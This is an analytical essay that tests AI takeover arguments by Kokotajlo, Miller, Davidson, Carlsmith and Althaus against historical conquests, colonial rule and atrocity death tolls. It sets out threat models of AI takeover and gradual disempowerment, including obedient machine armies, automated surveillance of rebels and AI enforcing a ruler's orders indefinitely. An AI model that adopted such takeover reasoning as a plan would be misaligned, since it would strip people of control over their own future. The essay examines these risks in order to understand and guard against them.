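In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small group with a modest lead in technology and strategy can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal, never with more than a few thousand men.

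Kokotajlo's cases of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are better evidence that a small group can exploit other people's quarrels than that better weapons are enough. As critics usually point out, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so set off a civil war that helped Pizarro. Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, but he took ports and did not try to rule the interior. The need for allies also limited what the conquerors could take. Tlaxcala kept its own government and won exemptions from Spanish taxes, whereas a group with automated armies might have no allies to reward.

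The economist James Miller has collected precedents for thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong. He compares the position humanity could be in to that of Aboriginal Australians, whose wishes the British treated as negligible. Other examples involve no sudden attack. The East India Company began as a trading firm and gradually acquired an army, courts and tax revenue. In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him against rebels, and they stayed to rule China.

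Miller wanted to show that fears about AI resemble things that have already happened, and he succeeds. But he looked for disasters, so his list can't show how often the strong treat the weak this way. The analogy with Australia is also about machines taking power from everyone. The British, by contrast, were people with a conscience to appeal to, though such appeals did little good in Tasmania.

### Who would seize power?

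In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than the average person to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Suppose one person in 100 enjoys cruelty, and such people are 20 times as likely as others to take over. The chance that the person who takes over enjoys cruelty is then 20 in 119, or about 17 per cent. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, partly because people are more prone to sadism and revenge.

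He also gives a reason for hope. Many ruthless people mistreat others to get ahead, and someone who already rules the world and has every material comfort has less reason to do so.

The historical cases offer limited support for either point. Hitler and Stalin fit the argument about selection, but Qianlong and Philip III inherited their thrones. Security also did not reliably make rulers gentler. Philip expelled the Moriscos in peacetime, Qianlong's patrols hunted Dzungar refugees after he had won, and Stalin deported the Chechens when the German army was already retreating. But none of these men had wealth close to what Davidson describes, and all of them could still imagine losing power.

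### Respect for people who want something else

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about human values. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he discusses "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for the raw materials. A strict utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to replace us, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the problem isn't just Clippy's particular goal. Carlsmith argues that human ethics also includes what he calls niceness, which means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it, even when their values differ from one's own.

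Carlsmith gives the example of a human sect whose members love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Then the sect grows richer by honest means until it is more powerful than everyone else combined. It still respects other people's rights and leaves them ample space to live as they like, but it turns most of the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they own.

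The four tests capture that difference. Everyone outside the sect would keep their lives, homes and customs but have little say in anything else, and few subject peoples in history did as well.

Some people clearly have the ethic that Carlsmith describes. India leaves the Sentinelese alone, and Brazilian officials spent 26 years protecting a man who shot arrows at them. Neither policy required much sacrifice. Rulers usually set aside respect for a subject people when it threatened something they badly wanted, such as Charles V's silver. The best counterexample is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Moral conviction can therefore make a powerful state accept a serious loss, but in the same period Britain let settlers take over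 Tasmania.

Carlsmith's ethic also has an exception that conquerors have abused. He accepts that preventing torture or genocide can justify intervening in other people's affairs. Vitoria made a similar exception for human sacrifice, and it helped to justify an empire. Bentinck was right to ban the burning of widows, so the exception can't simply be dropped, but the stronger side decides when it applies.

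### Did fanaticism cause the worst atrocities?

Althaus and colleagues think that, of the values held by people in power, those of ideological fanaticism have done the most harm. They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They collected 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 per cent. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of these ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, mainly to competition between great powers.

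They also classified the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths, or 69 per cent, and clearly non-fanatical ones for 40 million, or 16 per cent. Democracies accounted for less than 3 per cent.

These totals depend on some debatable choices. The Second World War counts as three of the ten atrocities. If it counted as one, fanaticism would explain six of the remaining eight, and two more events would join the list. Althaus and colleagues include Ukraine's famine of 1932–33 because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush the independence movement. Historians dispute this. They leave out famines they consider unintended, including those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one during Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million.

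Adding those famines wouldn't overturn the main result. If we count the Indian famines as non-fanatical, the fanatical share falls from 69 to about 62 per cent. If we also count the Great Leap Forward as non-fanatical, it falls to about 56 per cent, although ideology was a major cause of that famine.

Another objection is that the argument is circular, since anyone who looks only at deliberate mass killing is bound to find fanatics. Althaus and colleagues reply that people also kill deliberately for profit or strategic advantage, as in the Congo. This is a fair answer, but their definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use extreme violence, so every atrocity on the list automatically meets one of the three conditions, and only the other two, certainty and hatred, can distinguish fanatics from other killers.

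It is also hard to decide which killings count against which ideology. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Indonesian sociologist raised the massacres of 1965–66, in which the Indonesian army and its allies killed 500,000 to 1 million supposed communists with American encouragement. Althaus and colleagues blamed fanatical anti-communism and called American support a failure to live up to liberal principles. Another commenter objected that communists defend their own record the same way. The reply was that liberal states have to hide such actions from their voters and courts, while a communist party that abolishes independent courts is following its design. That difference is real, but it did not protect the Indonesians who were killed.

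### Or did unequal power?

A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection that magically removing fanaticism from the world would prevent the next Hitler but not another conqueror like Genghis Khan, who didn't think his enemies were evil and just wanted an empire. The reader considered the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism the biggest atrocities in history, and thought both happened because one side was so much stronger than the other.

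Starting in 1800 leaves the Mongols out. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser used death tolls collected by the writer Matthew White to rank atrocities by the share of the world's population they killed. These are the ten largest that lasted no more than about thirty years:

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests of Chinggis Khan, 1206–27 | 37.5 million | 9.5% |
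| An Lushan rebellion, 755–63 | 13 million | 5.6% |
| Xin dynasty, 9–24 | 10 million | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming, 1635–62 | 25 million | 4.6% |
| Second World War, 1939–48 | 66 million | 2.9% |
| Fall of the Yuan, 1340–70 | 7.5 million | 1.9% |
| Mao's China, 1949–76 | 40 million | 1.6% |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20 million | 1.6% |
| Thirty Years War, 1618–48 | 7.5 million | 1.4% |
| Stalin's Soviet Union, 1928–53 | 20 million | 1.0% |

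Six of the ten began before 1800, including the top four. The older numbers are very uncertain. *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology*, a critical essay on White's work, notes that White often could not find a source for figures that popular books repeated. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, concludes that the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries were at least as bloody per head as the twentieth only if a few very imprecise estimates are about right. Still, the Mongol conquests would match the Second World War's share even if the Mongol figure were cut by more than two-thirds.

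The period Althaus and colleagues chose does favour their theory, but the earlier cases give little support to the rival theory. An Lushan's rebellion and the fall of the Xin and Yuan dynasties were mainly civil wars, and the armies of the Thirty Years War were fairly evenly matched. The critic has better evidence in the events Muehlhauser left off his ranking because they lasted too long, such as the conquest of the Americas (15 million deaths by White's count) and the Atlantic slave trade (16 million).

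The two sides also disagreed about whether Chinggis Khan was a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues cite evidence that he believed Heaven had destined him to rule and treated anyone who denied this as an enemy. The critic thought this mattered little compared with the Mongols' religious tolerance. The essay defines fanaticism by certainty, hatred and violence. The Mongols had the certainty and the violence but not much of the hatred, since they generally spared people who submitted. Their example suggests that a conqueror can empty a city without having all three traits.

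Althaus and colleagues also replied more generally, arguing that wars are more likely between equals because a hopelessly weaker side gives in or loses quickly. They cited the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no rival and wars between states were rare. On this view, the dominant side's beliefs matter most.

This is a good point about war but a weaker one about domination, since a people that gives in quickly can still lose its land and schools. Those years also included the Rwandan genocide and the Second Congo War, in which White estimates that 3.8 million people died. The United States was much stronger than anyone involved, but it wasn't governing either country.

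Some of the evidence in the earlier sections supports each position. Unequal power can't explain why some subject peoples fared much better than others, because all of them were at the mercy of someone stronger. Qianlong exterminated the Dzungars but taxed the Muslims of the oasis towns, though he had overwhelming power over both. Values and interests explain this kind of difference better. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines values and interests in a model where groups kill to gain territory and care less about people outside their own group. Using data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion matters more than ethnicity.

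The critic's argument about the future is stronger. A dominant power that is benevolent today may change its values, as happened to Granada's Muslims and the Ottoman Armenians, and the only protection then is the ability to resist it. Another commenter warned against eliminating all inequalities of power, because conquest and the fear of it had also spread useful ideas, including good philosophy. Siam adopted European schools and laws without being conquered, which suggests that such ideas can spread with less harm, though it acted partly because of the threat of conquest.

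### When rulers no longer need their subjects

Many rulers tolerated subject peoples because persecution would have deprived them of taxes, workers and local help. Two works published in 2025 argue that AI could weaken this protection even if nobody stages a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and economies have served people partly because they could not run without them, and that this pressure fades as AI takes over more of the work. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with oil doesn't need educated, productive citizens to tax, and it often neglects them. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money.

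In the invented Ottoman province, banning Christianity cost the treasury 350,000 coins a year, most of what it received. If automated mines brought in another 100 million coins a year, the same loss would be about a third of 1 per cent of revenue, and a governor who disliked Christians might decide he could afford it. But he would also gain very little by taking the Christians' farms. When neither persecution nor toleration costs a ruler much, what he wants matters more, which supports the emphasis Althaus and colleagues put on values.

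Losing their economic value wouldn't be entirely bad for subject peoples, because the need for labour protected some of them but also gave rulers a reason to enslave them. Besides the deaths in the Atlantic slave trade, White attributes 10 million to the Congo Free State, where Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect rubber. Someone with tireless machines would have no such reason to force people to work. The danger would be more like what happened in Tasmania, where the settlers had no use for the people whose land they took.

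Tasmania's settlers wanted the land, however, and great abundance might weaken that motive too. A group that controlled a million times the resources of today's Earth could leave everyone else the whole planet and give up only a millionth of what it had. India similarly gives up little by leaving North Sentinel Island to its inhabitants.

That might not be enough, for several reasons. Some goals have no natural limit. A ruler who wanted as much pleasure, or as many paperclips, as possible would see giving up even a millionth of their resources as waste. Other rulers might not care what happens to their subjects. Canada could easily have afforded to run its residential schools more safely, but officials rejected Bryce's proposals partly because of the expense. Althaus and colleagues count only deliberate killing, partly because they expect technology to end unintended deaths from hunger and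 disease. But a cure helps a subject people only if its owners share it, so Althaus and colleagues' figures may understate the danger from indifference.

People also compete for rank, and material abundance can't give everyone high rank. The Ottomans, for example, required churches to be lower than mosques, though this brought in no revenue. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that people with fewer material needs would put more energy into competing for status, and Althaus and colleagues agreed that this was possible.

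The worst case is a ruler who wants others to suffer. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and also said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such a fate. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent did. The samples were small, averaging about 180 people per country, and agreeing with a survey question is much easier than torturing someone. Still, given these answers, we can't assume that everyone would be generous if it required no sacrifice.

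### Would domination still end?

Domination has usually ended because people resisted, a rival won or the rulers changed. Algerians fought until France left. The Red Army stopped Nazi planners from carrying out most of their programme. The Chechens went home after Stalin died and his successor denounced their deportation. Rulers' own forces could also abandon them, as most of Gonzalo Pizarro's army did near Cuzco in 1548.

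AI could weaken each of these checks. Machines built to obey would not desert, and automated surveillance could find rebels before they organized. Outlasting a ruler might help a people less if AI systems kept enforcing his instructions after he died. Althaus and colleagues worry especially about fanatics, who are sure they are right and would try to make their values permanent. Such control might still fail, because systems can break down and the ruling group can quarrel.

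Althaus and colleagues think rival powers could also share the future indefinitely, with fanatics permanently ruling some part of it. This might prevent any one group from taking everything, but it could do little for the people under the fanatics' control, just as the rule against conquest has done little for minorities inside recognized states.

Carlsmith hopes that people and AI systems with different values will go through a period when neither side can dominate the other, which would give both practical reasons to agree on fair terms. The same could be true of rival human groups. But both sides also had something to offer when they agreed to the Treaty of Granada, and the winners broke it once they held the city.

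To do better, the weaker side would need some way to enforce its terms after losing the power to fight. One possibility is to build the limits into the AI systems. Althaus and colleagues support Forethought's proposals that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and check it for hidden loyalties to particular people. If soldiers, police and officials were machines that refused to carry out massacres, a ruler who ordered one would have nobody to do it. This would work only while the ruler could not retrain or replace the machines.
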